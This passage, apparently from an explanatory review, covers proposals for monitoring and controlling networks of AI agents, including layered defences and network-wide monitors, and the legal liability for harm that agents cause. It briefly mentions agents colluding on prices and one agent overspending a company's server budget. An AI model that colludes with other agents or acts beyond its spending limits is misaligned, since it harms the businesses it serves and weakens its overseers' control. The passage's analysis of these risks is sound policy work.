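Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. One agent might collect company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could have written alone. Developers who tested only the individual agents might not notice when the group became far more capable.

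Tomašev and colleagues propose a defence with four layers. Market rules limit what agents can do to each other, every agent has to meet minimum safety standards, monitors watch the whole network, and outside institutions provide law and insurance. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may drive out careful ones unless customers can recognise the careful ones and will pay more for them.

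Individual models have improved greatly since December 2025, which makes it less likely that general ability will appear first in a group of limited agents. The argument for monitoring groups doesn't depend on that happening, since agents can collude on prices without general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues think groups may be easier to control than a single powerful system, because regulators can observe messages and transactions more easily than a model's internal workings. Their reasoning holds in a closed market with registered agents and complete records, but it is much less convincing when agents meet on the open web and their owners keep the logs private.

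### Who is legally responsible

An AI agent is not a legal person, so anyone who suffers a loss has to make a claim against a person or company. For contracts, it is often clear who is responsible. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, but both texts imply that the buyer could not get out of the chair order just because no employee had read it.

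The model law also offers countries a rule that a party may not rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This rule would not have protected the company whose agent overspent on servers, because the supplier could not have known that the limit had changed.

Courts have also been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who relied on wrong information from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

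Liability is harder to assign when the harm falls outside a contract, especially when several agents contributed. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. These rules come close to covering joint systems, but they compensate individuals for injury, property damage and loss of data, and would not compensate a company for a bad deal.

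Official guidance has focused on an organisation's own agents. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and Australia's signals intelligence agency issued advice with its Five Eyes partners the same year. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on single agents. They leave the legal analysis of joint systems to lawyers but point out gaps, including harm that results from many reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to sue.

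Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, under which a firm can be liable before anyone has established which employee was at fault. A firm has a registered name, assets and directors, but agents that met through a web search have none of these, so the marketplace would have to create substitutes. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond before taking on risky tasks and lose it if an independent overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Insurance could cover losses for which nobody was clearly to blame.
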